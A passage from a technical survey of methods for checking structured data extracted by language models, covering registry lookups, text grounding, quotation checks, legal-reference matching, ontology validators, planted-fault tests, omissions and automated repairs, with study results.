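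The registry is more useful for codes that are real but out of date. In the first three settings, 3.6% to 4.7% of the distinct codes were inactive. A program that checks only whether a code has ever existed would pass them. The result also depends on which edition the program checks against. The models mixed in codes from extensions belonging to particular organisations, such as Britain's National Health Service and the American healthcare company Kaiser Permanente. Those codes are real, but they may be missing from the edition a hospital uses.

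A code that fails the format test can still have the right meaning. For "MCV", a blood measurement, GPT-5.2 sometimes returned 787-2, the correct code for MCV in LOINC, a vocabulary for laboratory tests that is separate from SNOMED CT. For the same abbreviation it also returned 33728-7, the LOINC code for the size of a tumour. Both codes fail the SNOMED CT format test, and only a lookup in LOINC shows that 787-2 is the one that matches MCV.

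Short abbreviations for blood tests led to the most invented codes in all three models. In the first setting, the prompt required a code for every phrase, much like a required field in a schema. The second setting let the models return a row of zeros instead of an uncertain code, but 12.2% to 18.8% of their codes still did not exist.

### Real codes that are still wrong

Retrieval almost eliminated invented codes, as one would expect when a model chooses from a list of real codes. In the fourth setting, GPT-5.2 produced none and the two Claude models produced one each.

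The codes still often differed from the reference. Born and colleagues scored each concept by overlap, dividing the number of characters that both the model and the reference assigned to it by the number that either did. With retrieval, the models' average overlap was 11.7% to 14.6%, compared with 4.8% to 9.0% in the third setting. KIRI, a dictionary-based program trained on other summaries from the same collection, reached 50.5%. With retrieval, the models scored 41% to 45% on a more lenient measure that gives partial credit for concepts with similar meanings, so many of the mismatched codes were close in meaning to the reference codes.

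The study's overlap score shows a modest gain with retrieval and is a safer comparison than precision. Precision was 68% to 72% in the third setting and 16% to 20% with retrieval. At most 45% of codes were right when the phrases were supplied, so the first range probably measures only whether the models found the right phrases, not whether the codes were right.

One likely reason for the low accuracy is that the search compares names. An abbreviation such as "MCV" may not resemble the full name of its concept, and if the right concept isn't among the five candidates, the model cannot choose it. An existence test won't detect the wrong choice because all the candidates exist.

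The table probably understates the accuracy of the three models, because the researchers revised the reference labels using a competing system sold by their employer, Emtelligent. Claude Haiku 4.5 removed 13% of that system's labels as wrong or irrelevant, and the rest took priority over the original ones. For example, the original label for a creatinine test was "Creatinine measurement" and the revised one is "Creatinine measurement, serum", so a model that returned the original code would now be marked wrong. Born and colleagues acknowledge that this method favours their own product, which scored 87.8% when the phrases were supplied.

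The share of nonexistent codes is the more reliable figure because it depends on the published registry, not anyone's labels. It matters less to a hospital, though, because most of the wrong codes were real. Newer models have since replaced all three, so both figures may have changed.

### Finding names in the source text

Many extracted items have no registry, and a registry can't show whether a document mentions an item. Grounding checks test for that, and the simplest one searches the source for the exact string the model returned.

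Wesslund and colleagues, who also measured ontology conformance in their study of annual reports, checked relationships that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from Volvo's report with the hand-made ontology. Their program searched the five-sentence passage each relationship came from for its subject (the source of the relationship) and its object (the target). It failed to find 65.2% of the subjects and 22.5% of the objects.

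Most of these flags were false alarms. Models often replace "it" or "the company" with a name from earlier in the document, which makes the output more useful but breaks the string match. Financial prose also leaves out the subject of a fact. For example, "Net cash was SEK 27.1 bn" does not name the group that holds the cash. Objects are more often amounts or dates, which a model can copy unchanged. Wesslund and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference between the two rates.

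In a second stage, a language model received the passage and any entity the string search had failed to find, and judged whether the entity was present in some other form. This cut the flagged share to 1.6% of subjects and 0.24% of objects.

| Method | Subjects flagged | Objects flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Exact string search | 65.2% | 22.5% |
| String search, then a model as judge | 1.6% | 0.24% |

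The low figures depend heavily on the judge, which cleared almost 64% of all subjects. The researchers checked ten of its decisions by hand and found all ten correct, but a sample that small is still compatible with an error rate of up to 26%. If 26% of its clearances were wrong, about 18% of all subjects would have no basis in the passage. Checking a few hundred decisions would narrow the range considerably.

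Because the string search runs first, the judge never reviews an entity that the search finds. If a passage mentions both Volvo and a supplier, and the model assigns the supplier's revenue to Volvo, the search finds both "Volvo" and the amount, and neither stage checks whether the amount belongs to Volvo.

### Checking quoted evidence

A stricter approach requires the model to quote the passage that supports each relationship, so that a program can test whether the quotation is genuine. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used this method on 2,000 climate papers. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the PDFs and returned relationships with quotations. Separate software converted the PDFs to text, and a program scored each quotation's similarity to that text from 0 to 100%.

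Quotations below a threshold counted as hallucinations. The measured rate depended on the threshold and, even more, on whether the count included quotations that described tables and figures:

| Similarity threshold | All quotations | Without tables and figures |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.7% | 1.4% |
| 75% | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 70% | 6.1% | 0.6% |

The highest rate is about twelve times the lowest, although the model and the papers are the same. Tables have such a large effect because Gemini and the conversion software turn them into text differently. In one case, the model extracted the plausible claim that a weather forecasting system has 137 levels, but the program could not find the quotation. Such a mismatch may mean that the model invented the quotation or that the two systems read the table differently. Leaving out tables and figures avoids this ambiguity but doesn't show that the evidence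 from them was sound.

Lowering the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more altered quotations pass. Suppose the model quotes the Norvik text as "Norvik bought Halden Labs in 2012." The original has 2021, so two of the sentence's 34 characters differ. The similarity formula used for duplicate names gives a score of 1 − 2/34 = 0.94, well above all three thresholds. In a long quotation, even a missing "not" would barely change the score. A program can reduce this risk by requiring an exact match for numbers and allowing small differences elsewhere.

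In the full pipeline, the quotation check ran after a check on classes and relationship types and rejected 1,014 of the remaining 28,914 relationships. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a judge, rated 835 of those 1,014 correct. Removing all 1,014 raised the share of correct relationships only from 94.3% to 94.7%.

The judge found no errors in 82% of the rejected relationships, but it compared each one with its quotation and not with the paper. It would have accepted a relationship if the model had invented both the relationship and a quotation that supported it. Some of the 835 may therefore be fabrications, and the share of false alarms may be lower than 82%. The judge did find errors in the other 18%, compared with about 5% of the relationships that passed, so a quotation that cannot be found is at least a weak warning sign. Acharya and colleagues value the check mainly because it lets readers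 trace each relationship to a passage.

### Matching legal references by number and year

Legal references suit text matching better than company names or quotations do, because most of them contain a number and a year. *From Judgments to Issues*, published in July 2026, uses this to check the references that DeepSeek V3 extracts from Italian tax judgments. A reference to a law, court decision or administrative document passes if any of three tests finds it in the judgment:

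1. The program removes capitals, spaces and punctuation from the reference and the judgment, then searches for the reference.
2. A library called Linkoln converts legal references to standard identifiers, and the program compares the identifiers.
3. The program searches for the reference's number, then for its year within 100 characters on either side.

The third test allows for abbreviations. For example, "Cass. n. 26689 del 2022" in the judgment and "Cassazione n. 26689/2022" in the model's output are different strings, but they have the same number and year.

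General principles, such as proportionality, have no number or year, so two experts in tax law drew up a list of 182 accepted principles and their variant names. The checker passes a principle only if it is on the list and a text search finds it in the judgment.

The experts tested the checker on 264 references from 50 judgments:

| | Fabricated | Genuine |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 29 | 7 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 226 |

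The check caught 29 of 31 fabricated references (94%) and wrongly flagged 7 of 233 real ones (3%). Removing the flagged references lowered the share of fabricated ones from 11.7% to 0.9%.

Much of this success comes from the list of principles. Of the 31 fabricated references, 20 were supposed principles, and the checker caught all 20. In 12 of those 20 cases, the concept appeared in the judgment but was not a legal principle, so "fabricated" describes them only loosely. Among the other types of reference, 11 of 235 were fabricated, and the checker caught 9 (82%). That rate is still good, but 11 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

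Both missed references were to court decisions. The judgment contained their numbers and years, but the model had named the wrong court. The third test ignores the court, so a reference to decision 318 of 2024 passes whether the model attributes it to a local tax court or to the Supreme Court. Requiring the court's name to match would catch this error, but it would also bring back false alarms from abbreviations. The checker can also miss fabricated references when the model groups several references in one item. The program removes such an item only if it flags every reference it identifies there, so a fabricated reference can remain if it is grouped with a genuine one.

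A reference can also be genuine but irrelevant. After filtering, the experts considered only about 73% of the references relevant to the legal question the model had attached them to. Most of the others did appear in the judgment, but the text search cannot distinguish, for example, a law the judge relied on from one that a party only cited in its argument.

### When every name is in the text

The Norvik output has a similar problem. An exact string search of the source text for each entity's name finds Norvik, Halden Labs, Ida Berg and the H2 sensor, but flags e4 because "Halden Laboratories" is not in the text. If the model had added Halden Chemicals, a fabrication that all the earlier checks miss, the search would flag that too.

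The program flagged e4 because of a spelling difference. Once it treats "Laboratories" and "Labs" as the same word, or merges e4 into e2, it can find both companies in r1 in the text, along with the year, 2021. The relationship then passes, even though it wrongly has Halden Labs buying Norvik. A company register would confirm that both companies exist, but it would expose the error only if it also recorded who owns whom.

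Asking the model for evidence doesn't help either. It could support r1 with the quotation "Norvik bought Halden Labs in 2021", which matches the source exactly but states the opposite relationship.

A rule that the source of a relationship must come before its target in the quotation would catch r1, because Norvik comes first in the sentence. But the rule fails on passive sentences. It would flag r2, which correctly states that Ida Berg founded Halden Labs, because the text reads "Halden Labs was founded by Ida Berg".

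To tell these cases apart, a checker has to interpret the sentence. In the last step of their pipeline, Acharya and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Flash to check whether each quotation supports its relationship. This could in principle catch a reversal like r1, but the checker was too strict. In a sample that three people labelled, the majority judged 79% of the rejected relationships correct. For example, one quotation described an upgrade of a climate model's land component to CLM4.0 but did not name the climate model. The checker rejected the relationship between the two, while people who knew the rest of the paper accepted it.

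## How many errors the checks catch, and how often they are wrong

Measuring a catch rate or a false-alarm rate requires outputs whose errors are already known. The easiest way to get them is to plant defects in correct outputs. Researchers can also compare real model outputs with known correct answers, which usually gives much lower catch rates.

### Planted defects in argument graphs

*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, from October 2026, started with 112 short texts that people had annotated as argument graphs, in which statements support or attack a main claim. A program converted the annotations to a schema with identifiers, references and closed lists of values, much like the Norvik output. The researchers then damaged the graphs one defect at a time, by removing a required field, duplicating an identifier, or creating a dangling reference or a cycle of support.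 This produced 404 defective graphs.

A deterministic validator checked each graph. Gemini 3.7 Flash, prompted to act as a reviewer, also checked each graph, defective or correct, in three separate passes.

| Planted defect | Graphs | Validator | Gemini, at least one run | Gemini, all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing field | 111 | 100% | 96% | 93% |
| Duplicate identifier | 111 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
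| Dangling reference | 112 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Support cycle | 70 | 100% | 97% | 97% |

The validator was bound to have a 100% catch rate and a 0% false-alarm rate, because all 112 original graphs had passed it and the researchers discarded any damaged graph in which it found something other than the intended defect. Its perfect score therefore confirms only that a correctly written program finds every defect of the kinds it tests for.

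Gemini found nearly all the defects, but it wrongly flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs (9.8%), and its result for 6.2% of the correct graphs changed between identical runs. One cause was that Gemini sometimes treated a premise that blocks an argument as one that supports it. It flagged 13.8% of the correct graphs with such premises and 5.6% of the others. A review took a median of 2.8 seconds, compared with about a millisecond for the validator. The graphs had only three to ten nodes, so Gemini might miss more defects in larger ones.

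### A property that the schema does not declare

The researchers also had Gemini write its own version of each graph. The schema had closed lists for the type of statement, the standard of proof and whether an argument was for or against a claim. Gemini never used a value outside these lists. A fourth field, the argument scheme, names the pattern of reasoning, such as an appeal to expert opinion. The schema allowed any text in this field, and the instruction to use names from a standard taxonomy was only in the prompt.

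In 24 of the 112 graphs (21%), Gemini used at least one scheme that is not in the taxonomy. One example is `undercutter_argument`, which is a way of attacking an argument, not a scheme. The validator passed all of these graphs because it had no list to check the names against. The researchers argue that a reviewer would have had no criterion to apply either. That claim may be too strong, because in the first experiment Gemini often objected to schemes that a program had filled in mechanically, and most of those objections were correct.

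Checking against a closed list of schemes would catch the invented ones, but it would also cause false alarms. Besides the 27 arguments with invented schemes, another 32 used variant names for real ones. A check that required an exact match would flag all 59, and more than half of those flags would be false alarms.

### Ontology checks on real answers

*What Does an Ontology Catch?*, also from October 2026, used both planted faults and real errors. Seven models answered 210 questions about UniProt, a public database of proteins, three times each, which gave 4,410 answers. For each answer, the model wrote a query in SPARQL, a language for searching knowledge graphs, ran it and reported the result. The checks could be applied to 3,383 answers, and 15.5% of those answers were wrong.

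A query has much the same parts as an extracted graph. A search for the founder of Halden Labs, for example, uses the relationship type `founded` to join a known company to an unknown person. The checks tested whether the ontology declares every class and relationship type in the query, whether both endpoints have permitted classes, and whether anything would have to belong to two incompatible classes. A JSON validator applies the same rules to extracted relationships, so a missing term or an overly narrow rule causes the same false alarms in both. The main difference is that a program can run a query, and a query with an invented name usually returns nothing, which warns the developer even without an ontology.

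The researchers compared rules from five ontologies. One is the curated ontology that UniProt's own experts publish. A program derived another from the database by listing which classes and relationship types occur together at least five times. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the other three from a summary of the data and some sample entries. The table also includes two checks that need no ontology. One flags every query with an empty result, and the other asks a language model to judge the answer.

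| Check | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged | Planted faults caught | Correct queries flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curated ontology | 18.9% | 16.8% | 60.1% | 15.0% |
| Data-derived ontology | 8.2% | 3.5% | 75.6% | 9.7% |
| Three model-written ontologies | 6.7–43.4% | 3.2–24.3% | 54.5–69.6% | 1.2–29.4% |
| Empty result | 2.5% | 0.1% | 79.2% | 0.0% |
| Language model as judge | 40.3% | 16.2% | 98.0–98.7% | 11.4–11.6% |

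The first two columns of figures describe real answers. The curated ontology flagged fewer than one in five wrong answers and almost the same share of correct ones. In 1,000 answers, of which 155 are wrong, it would flag 29 wrong answers and 142 correct ones, so 17% of its flags would be right. Random flags would be right 15.5% of the time. The difference is 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.3 to 6.3, so the curated ontology may have done no better than chance.

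The data-derived ontology would flag 13 wrong and 30 correct answers out of the same 1,000. It catches fewer errors, but 30% of its flags are right. The judge, which also read the question and the results, would flag 62 wrong and 137 correct answers. That is the best result of the three, though more than two thirds of its flags are false alarms. The paper cites a Google requirement that automatic code review tools keep false alarms below 10% of their flags, so that programmers continue to trust them.

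These shares depend on how often the models are wrong. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered 11.8% of 170 harder questions written by people correctly, so even random flags would mostly have fallen on wrong answers. The curated ontology beat random flags by 8.7 points on these questions. On questions about Rhea, a database of biochemical reactions, the database's curated ontology flagged 41.8% of Sonnet's wrong answers and 41.7% of its correct ones, so the flags did not help distinguish wrong answers from correct ones.

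Ontologies written by language models are unpredictable. Opus wrote three ontologies from the same material, but the third caught 43.4% of wrong answers and the first only 6.7%. The third also flagged 24.3% of correct answers. Ontologies written by two open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B, flagged about 60% of correct queries on average. Running a new ontology on outputs known to be correct would show how often it wrongly flags them before anyone relied on it.

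### Causes of false alarms

The researchers switched on the curated ontology's tests in stages, which shows how much each group of tests contributed:

| Tests in use | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Class tests | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| Class tests and endpoint classes | 8.0% | 8.8% |
| All tests, including undeclared names | 18.9% | 16.8% |

The class tests rarely flagged anything, but about half of their flags were right. Endpoint rules added flags to a larger share of the correct items than of the incorrect ones, and their flags were no more reliable than random ones. The test for undeclared names found the most errors and caused the most false alarms.

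Two annotators examined 32 of the false alarms, in which the rules had wrongly flagged correct answers, and agreed on the cause of 28. In 17 cases, the ontology did not declare a term that the data used. In the other 11, the check applied a closed-world reading and so treated a missing class as a violation.

Every curated ontology in the study had mismatches with its data. UniProt's declares that the property `maximum` holds decimal numbers, but all 139 of its values are integers. Rhea's omits four properties that each appear at least 15,000 times in the data. In a private graph with nearly a billion relationships, 94.2% of them used a different identifier from the one in the ontology, mostly because someone had renamed a term. Checks against that ontology flagged between 56% and 73% of the correct answers, depending on the model.

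The data-derived ontology avoids most of these conflicts because it describes what the database contains. For the same reason, it accepts any mistake that occurs in the database five times or more.

Rules based on arithmetic can be much more reliable. In *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents*, Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues (2025) tested whether the amounts that models extracted from receipts and invoices added up, with a tolerance of 0.5%. They also ran the rules on hand-corrected reference data. In two collections, 3.5% and 4.5% of these documents still broke a rule, which is a good estimate of the false-alarm rate for whole documents. The most common cause was a comma or point that the program misread as a decimal sign. Some receipts gave a discount only as a percentage, some were cut off or faded, and a few contained wrong sums.

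If the sum on a receipt is wrong, a faithful extraction will fail the arithmetic check. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) therefore recommends recording whether an inconsistency comes from the document or from the system that read it. Someone has to look at the document to find out, because the check can fail in either case.

False alarms also depend on which model produced the output. *Ranked by the Matcher* describes a validator that checks relationships extracted from reports on cyberattacks. Its developers tuned the rules on the output of strong models. Of the relationships the validator removed, 31% to 47% were correct for four models run through an online service, compared with 55% to 69% for three small models run on the researchers' own computer. The small models' relationships were about as accurate before validation, but these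 models assigned classes more loosely, so more of their true statements broke the rules. For Qwen2.5-7B, the only model run both ways, the share was 55% on the researchers' computer and 42% through the service.

These shares are approximate because a program classified relationships as correct or incorrect by comparing them with a reference. On a separate set of examples, no such program agreed with human reviewers more than 71% of the time.

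### Errors that no check flagged

The planted faults in the UniProt study show which kinds of error the ontologies can detect. Some faults replaced a name with an invented one. Others replaced a class, a relationship type or a particular item with one of a different type, or replaced an item with another of the same type. The last group changed the meaning of the query, for example by asking for the largest value instead of the smallest. The final column shows what the same number of flags as the curated ontology raised would catch if they were placed at random.

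| Planted fault | Number | Query returns nothing | Curated ontology | Data-derived ontology | Random flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented identifier | 2,986 | 80.5% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 48.1% |
| Swap, different type | 6,413 | 80.0% | 55.3% | 78.4% | 48.0% |
| Swap, same type | 1,554 | 46.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 47.9% |
| Change of meaning | 245 | 41.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 44.9% |

(The researchers based the overall catch rates on the 9,753 faults that changed the answer. The numbers here add up to more, apparently because they include faults that did not.)

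Checks against either ontology caught no changes of meaning and very few swaps within a type. Flagging queries at random would have caught far more of these faults. The language model judge caught all 41 changes of meaning it was given, because it could compare the query with the question.

Most real errors were of kinds that checks against the ontologies miss. The two annotators also examined 64 wrong answers that no check had flagged, and agreed on the kind of error in 41. In 21 of these, the query followed the wrong path through the graph, and in 13 it had the wrong filter or scope. In the paper's invented example of a wrong path, a model asked who founded Dublin writes a query for people who were born there. The query fits the ontology and returns real people. The annotators judged that almost none of the missed errors would have been detectable from structure, even with a flawless ontology.

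*Who Fails Where?* (2026) found a similar pattern when a language model extracted data from ultrasound reports on endometriosis. The model got 97.3% of dates and 92.7% of numbers right, and most of its errors in these fields were mechanical ones that rules could detect. In category and free-text fields, it got only 77.3% and 80.0% right, and the wrong values were well-formed, which made them harder for rules to detect.

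The checks often miss even a wrong class. In *Ranked by the Matcher*, 600 entities had a different class from the reference, but the validator raised only 75 flags for a wrong class, about one for every eight errors. The validator's table of permitted pairs rejects a relationship only when the two classes can never go together, so it misses a wrong class that still fits the relationship. The paper describes the validator's log as a count of the actions taken rather than the errors present.

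### Why planted faults flatter a check

The curated ontology caught 60.1% of planted faults but 18.9% of real errors. The gap was larger for the data-derived ontology, which caught 75.6% of planted faults and 8.2% of real errors.

When researchers plant faults to test a check, the catch rate depends partly on how many of each kind they plant. In the UniProt study, 84% of the planted faults were invented identifiers or swaps between types, which ontologies detect fairly well. If these had made up 16% of the faults and the other two kinds 84%, the same curated ontology would have caught about 12% of them all.

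*FinVerBench* (2026) shows the same dependence in financial statements. A rule-based verifier found all 738 errors that broke a link between two statements, because its rules test those links. It found only 160 of 516 arithmetic errors (31%), because many line items were missing from its data. Across all categories it missed 47% of errors, a figure that also depends on the mix of errors. Adding more rules isn't always possible, because some would flag correct statements as wrong. For example, a company's capital expenditure need not equal its cash flow from investing, which also includes acquisitions and sales.

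Sometimes the faults used to test a check come from the same source as the check. The researchers generated the UniProt type swaps from the data-derived ontology's record of which terms occur together, so nearly all the swaps produced combinations missing from that record, which are the combinations the ontology flags. The argument-graph study has the most extreme form of this problem, because it kept only the defects that its validator could detect.

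Planted faults are also more obvious than real ones. About 80% of the invented identifiers and type swaps led to an empty result, so a developer could have found them by running the query. Models that write queries can also run them, and they rarely submit an answer based on an empty result. Only 2.5% of their wrong answers came from one.

A model breaks fewer rules when its prompt includes them. The share of wrong answers caught by the curated check was 14.3 percentage points lower when the prompt included the curated ontology than when it included the data-derived one. Extraction prompts normally list the permitted classes and relationship types, so the model already avoids many of the errors that the validator looks for. The remaining errors mostly use only classes and types on the list.

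Language models used as checkers also do worse on real errors. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 147 errors from published corrections. The model's F1 score for finding the sentence with the error was only 10.6%, far below its score on artificial errors. Some of the corrections required background knowledge that simple word replacements do not.

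### When entities exchange names

The failure on swaps within a type follows from how these checks work. A structural check reads classes, relationship types and identifiers. It does not use what a name refers to. If two companies in an output exchange names and everything else stays in place, the check reads the same structure as before and must return the same verdict. In symbols:

V(π(x)) = V(x)

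Here x is the output, V is the verdict and π is any rearrangement of names among entities of the same class.

Suppose a text describes a chain of four acquisitions, in which company A bought B, B bought C, C bought D and D bought E. The five names can be arranged in the chain in 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways. All 120 versions pass the checks, because every class is on the list, every endpoint exists, no relationship repeats and nothing forms a cycle. But each version makes a different set of claims, so at most one can be right.

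The number is smaller if some companies have interchangeable roles. If A had bought the other four in the same year, the order of those four in the list would not matter. The 120 versions would then contain only five different sets of claims, one for each possible buyer, and at most one set would be right.

Passing the checks gives no reason to prefer the correct version to any of the other 119, so a user needs other evidence that the names are right. The chance that a passing output is correct is still higher than 1 in 120, because models often match names to roles correctly from the text.

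The reversed acquisition in r1 is the smallest case, with two companies and two versions. In larger cases, as in r1, searching the source text or a register for the names does not help. Registration numbers do not help either if they move with the names, because every number still matches its label.

Swapped names can go unnoticed even when the entities belong to different classes. If the names Norvik and Ida Berg are swapped in the example but the class fields stay the same, the output lists a person called Norvik and a company called Ida Berg. A validator given only the permitted classes accepts both. It would catch a mix-up of a person and a company only if a relationship pointed to the wrong one of the two.

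A reviewer with access to the source can in principle detect swapped entries, but a language model in that role may miss them. *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025) describes one such failure, with a table of data that people had extracted for a research review. The researchers deliberately swapped the entries of two columns and also swapped rows, so that data belonged to the wrong heading or the wrong source. When they asked a language model to check the table against the sources, it reported all 40 affected cells as correct and cited page numbers in support. Newer models may do better.

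### Omissions

Most consistency rules say that every item in the output must have some property. Deleting an item cannot break such a rule, as long as the program also deletes any relationships that point to it. A model can therefore leave out half the facts in a document and pass. The extreme case is an output with no content at all:

```json
{"entities": [], "relationships": []}
```

This output fits the schema for the Norvik task and has no undefined classes, duplicates or broken references. A check for a minimum number of items would catch it only if the developer knew in advance what the document must contain.

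Omissions can be the main kind of error. *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (2026) compared models on extracting 224 facts from satellite test records. Every error by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was a missing element in a list. Such errors are hard to spot because a list of two sensor directions looks as valid as a list of three. An older method, a program with fixed extraction rules, did much worse when the layout of the records changed, finding only 6.7% of the facts, but its failure was obvious because most fields were empty.

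Comparing the outputs of several models can miss omissions. *From Prompt to Variable* (2026) reports on a study of loan conditions in company filings, in which most errors were omissions. The researcher had language models reread the full text of 220 filings in which four models had all recorded no numerical threshold. The rereading found a threshold in 16 of them (7%). All 16 omissions came from a rule in the software that the four models shared, so their agreement was not evidence that the threshold was absent.

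A missing value can also disable a check. In the system by Hemmer and colleagues, the program tests an equation only if every field in it has a value. If a model extracts the wrong total and fails to extract the tax, the program may have no equation left that includes the total, and the error passes.

In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Conceptual Models*, Vasic, Reitemeyer and Fill had three models turn descriptions of 20 paintings into knowledge graphs. Every graph passed a syntax check, but compared with a museum's own data, which contained 820 statements about the paintings, each model left out between 12 and 26 statements and added between 71 and 79. The comparison counted any statement that was not in the museum's data as an addition, so some of the additions may be true. A syntax check is weaker than the other checks described here, but most of those would not have caught the omissions either.

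### Errors in valid class diagrams

Giannouris and Ananiadou's study of class diagrams includes a taxonomy of errors in syntactically correct diagrams. It covers classes, their attributes (such as a customer's address) and the relationships between them. The last column of the table, which is not part of the taxonomy, gives the conditions under which a consistency check could find each error.

| Part of the diagram | Error | Can a consistency check find it? |
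|---|---|---|
| Class | Missing | Only if a rule requires the class |
| Class | Extra | Only if there is a closed list of classes |
| Class | Misrepresented, such as a list of options drawn as a simple variable | Rarely |
| Attribute | Missing | Only if a rule requires the attribute |
| Attribute | Extra | Only if there is a closed list of attributes |
| Attribute | Wrong name or meaning | Only if the name is not on a closed list |
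| Relationship | Missing | Only if a rule sets a minimum |
| Relationship | Extra | Only if its endpoints are not permitted |
| Relationship | Duplicate | Yes |
| Relationship | Wrong type or direction | Only if it breaks a rule on endpoints |

Most of these conditions require a list of classes or rules that exists before the diagram. This task has no such list, because the purpose of drawing the diagram is to decide which classes a program needs. Duplicates are therefore the only error that a check can reliably find.

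Duplicates were a small share of the errors. When GPT-4o drew the diagram of the sample database from a single prompt, it gave 22 relationships the wrong type or direction. Splitting the work among several model calls reduced these to 3, but the diagram still had 10 missing and 9 extra attributes. In the eight smaller diagrams, splitting the work removed all duplicate, missing and extra relationships, but many still had the wrong type or direction. A check for duplicates would have gone from catching a few errors to catching none, even though the diagrams had improved. A check's catch rate can therefore fall because the model has stopped making the errors that are easy to detect.

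### What a violation is evidence of

A failed check can be much stronger evidence of an error than a passed check is of correctness. If every true output satisfies a rule, an output that breaks the rule must contain an error. For example, r3 cannot be correct as it stands under any reading of the Norvik text, because it refers to e7, which does not exist.

The argument holds only if the rule is right. References to missing items and shared identifiers are faults in any output. A rule that the ontology must declare every term can flag correct output, because the ontology may be incomplete, as the false alarms on UniProt show. The flags in that study were most reliable where the rule had few exceptions. When a query returned nothing, the answer was wrong in 81% of cases.

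A violation might also indicate errors elsewhere in the output. A model that uses identifiers inconsistently may also have made factual errors, or the document may have been difficult to process. If so, flags would help find outputs with errors that no rule describes.

Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) measured such a correlation in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*. They gave 1,162 puzzles to the open model Qwen3.5-27B. Each puzzle had a list of correlations between variables and a claim about which variable causes which. The model first wrote a graph of the possible causes in a fixed schema and then answered yes or no. A program tested whether the graph was consistent, for example whether its fields agreed with each other and whether its arrows could all hold without forming a cycle. The researchers also had the correct graph for each puzzle and repeated the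 test on a larger set of puzzles with renamed variables.

| Graph | Correct answers | Correct answers, renamed variables |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the correct graph | 97.2% | 96.6% |
| Consistent but not correct | 93.9% | 92.8% |
| Inconsistent | 91.1% | 90.1% |

In the first set, 18.4% of the graphs were inconsistent. The model gave a wrong answer for 8.9% of these, compared with about 3% of the consistent ones. Flagging every answer with an inconsistent graph would have caught about 40% of the wrong answers, but it would also have flagged about 17% of the correct ones. This catch rate is twice that of UniProt's curated ontology, at a similar false-alarm rate. About ten out of eleven flagged answers were still correct, because the model was rarely wrong.

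The conditions in this study favour the argument. The rules follow from the definition of the graph, so they cannot be incomplete in the way an ontology can. The answer also depends directly on the graph, so their errors are more likely to be connected than, say, a repeated company and a wrong date elsewhere in the same output. Part of the correlation may arise because difficult puzzles lead to both inconsistent graphs and wrong answers. That would not matter to a developer who only wants to know which outputs to review first.

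## What happens after a flag

A flag shows which item breaks a rule, but not what the correct item would be. In the Norvik output, relationship r3 has Halden Labs making e7, and no entity has that identifier. A developer can respond in six ways:

| Response | Effect on the Norvik output |
|---|---|
| Reject the output | The program discards all eight items, including the four correct ones |
| Ask again without an error message | The model writes a new output, which may have the same fault, another fault or none |
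| Ask again with the error message | The model can correct r3, but it may also change items that were right |
| Repair one part | A program or model edits r3 or the entity list and leaves the rest alone |
| Delete the faulty item | r3 disappears, and with it the fact that Halden Labs makes a product |
| Send it to a person | Someone reads the source text and links r3 to the H2 sensor |

A program could remove the flag by deleting r3, adding an invented product with the identifier e7, or changing the target of r3 to e5, the H2 sensor. The validator accepts all three results, but only the last one matches the text. Choosing the smallest change doesn't help, because each is a single edit.

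Extra rules can narrow the choice. `makes` must point to a Product, and e5 is the only Product in the output, so a program could find the right target without reading the text, though it couldn't do so if there were two Products. A rule that every Product needs a maker would exclude the first two edits, because they leave e5 without one, but deleting both e5 and r3 would also satisfy that rule.

Deleting one item can also lead to the deletion of others. Suppose the program deletes every flagged item and then runs the validator again. In the first round it deletes e2, e4 and r3. That leaves r1 without a source and r2 without a target, so the program deletes both in the second round. The remaining output passes every check, but it lists only Norvik, Ida Berg and the H2 sensor, with no relationships, so all three facts in the source text are missing.

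An error message can even lead the model to invent something. In Smirnov and colleagues' correction loop for planning domains, the advice for an undefined object was "Define a new object 'X' or use an existing one." Following either half of this advice would remove the flag on e7.

### Valid repairs and correct repairs

Terdalkar, Bonifati and Mauri (2025), in *Graph Repairs with Large Language Models*, measured how often a repair that removes a violation is also the right one. They used synthetic patient records and one rule, that no patient may take a medicine containing an ingredient they are allergic to. Each violation involves three links: the patient takes the medicine, the medicine contains the ingredient, and the patient is allergic to the ingredient. Deleting any one of these links removes the violation.

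The researchers planted 165 violations, so they knew which link to delete. In some cases they had added a wrong ingredient to the medicine, and the correct repair was to delete that ingredient. In the others, the ingredient was real and the correct repair was to delete the allergy. Six small open models proposed repairs, which the researchers scored in two ways:

validity = violations that the repair removes / all violations

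accuracy = repairs that exactly match the correct one / all violations

The table shows the results when the prompt described each violation in a fixed sentence and gave two examples of the answer format.

| Model | Validity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mistral | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version) | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| Phi-4 | 0.83 | 0.00 |
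| Llama 3.2 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

In all but two cases, Phi-4 deleted the record that the patient takes the medicine. Stopping the medicine would be sensible advice to a doctor, but deleting the record removes a true fact from the data. Mistral proposed the correct change but added invented changes to other entities, so some of its repairs were partly correct even though it scored zero.

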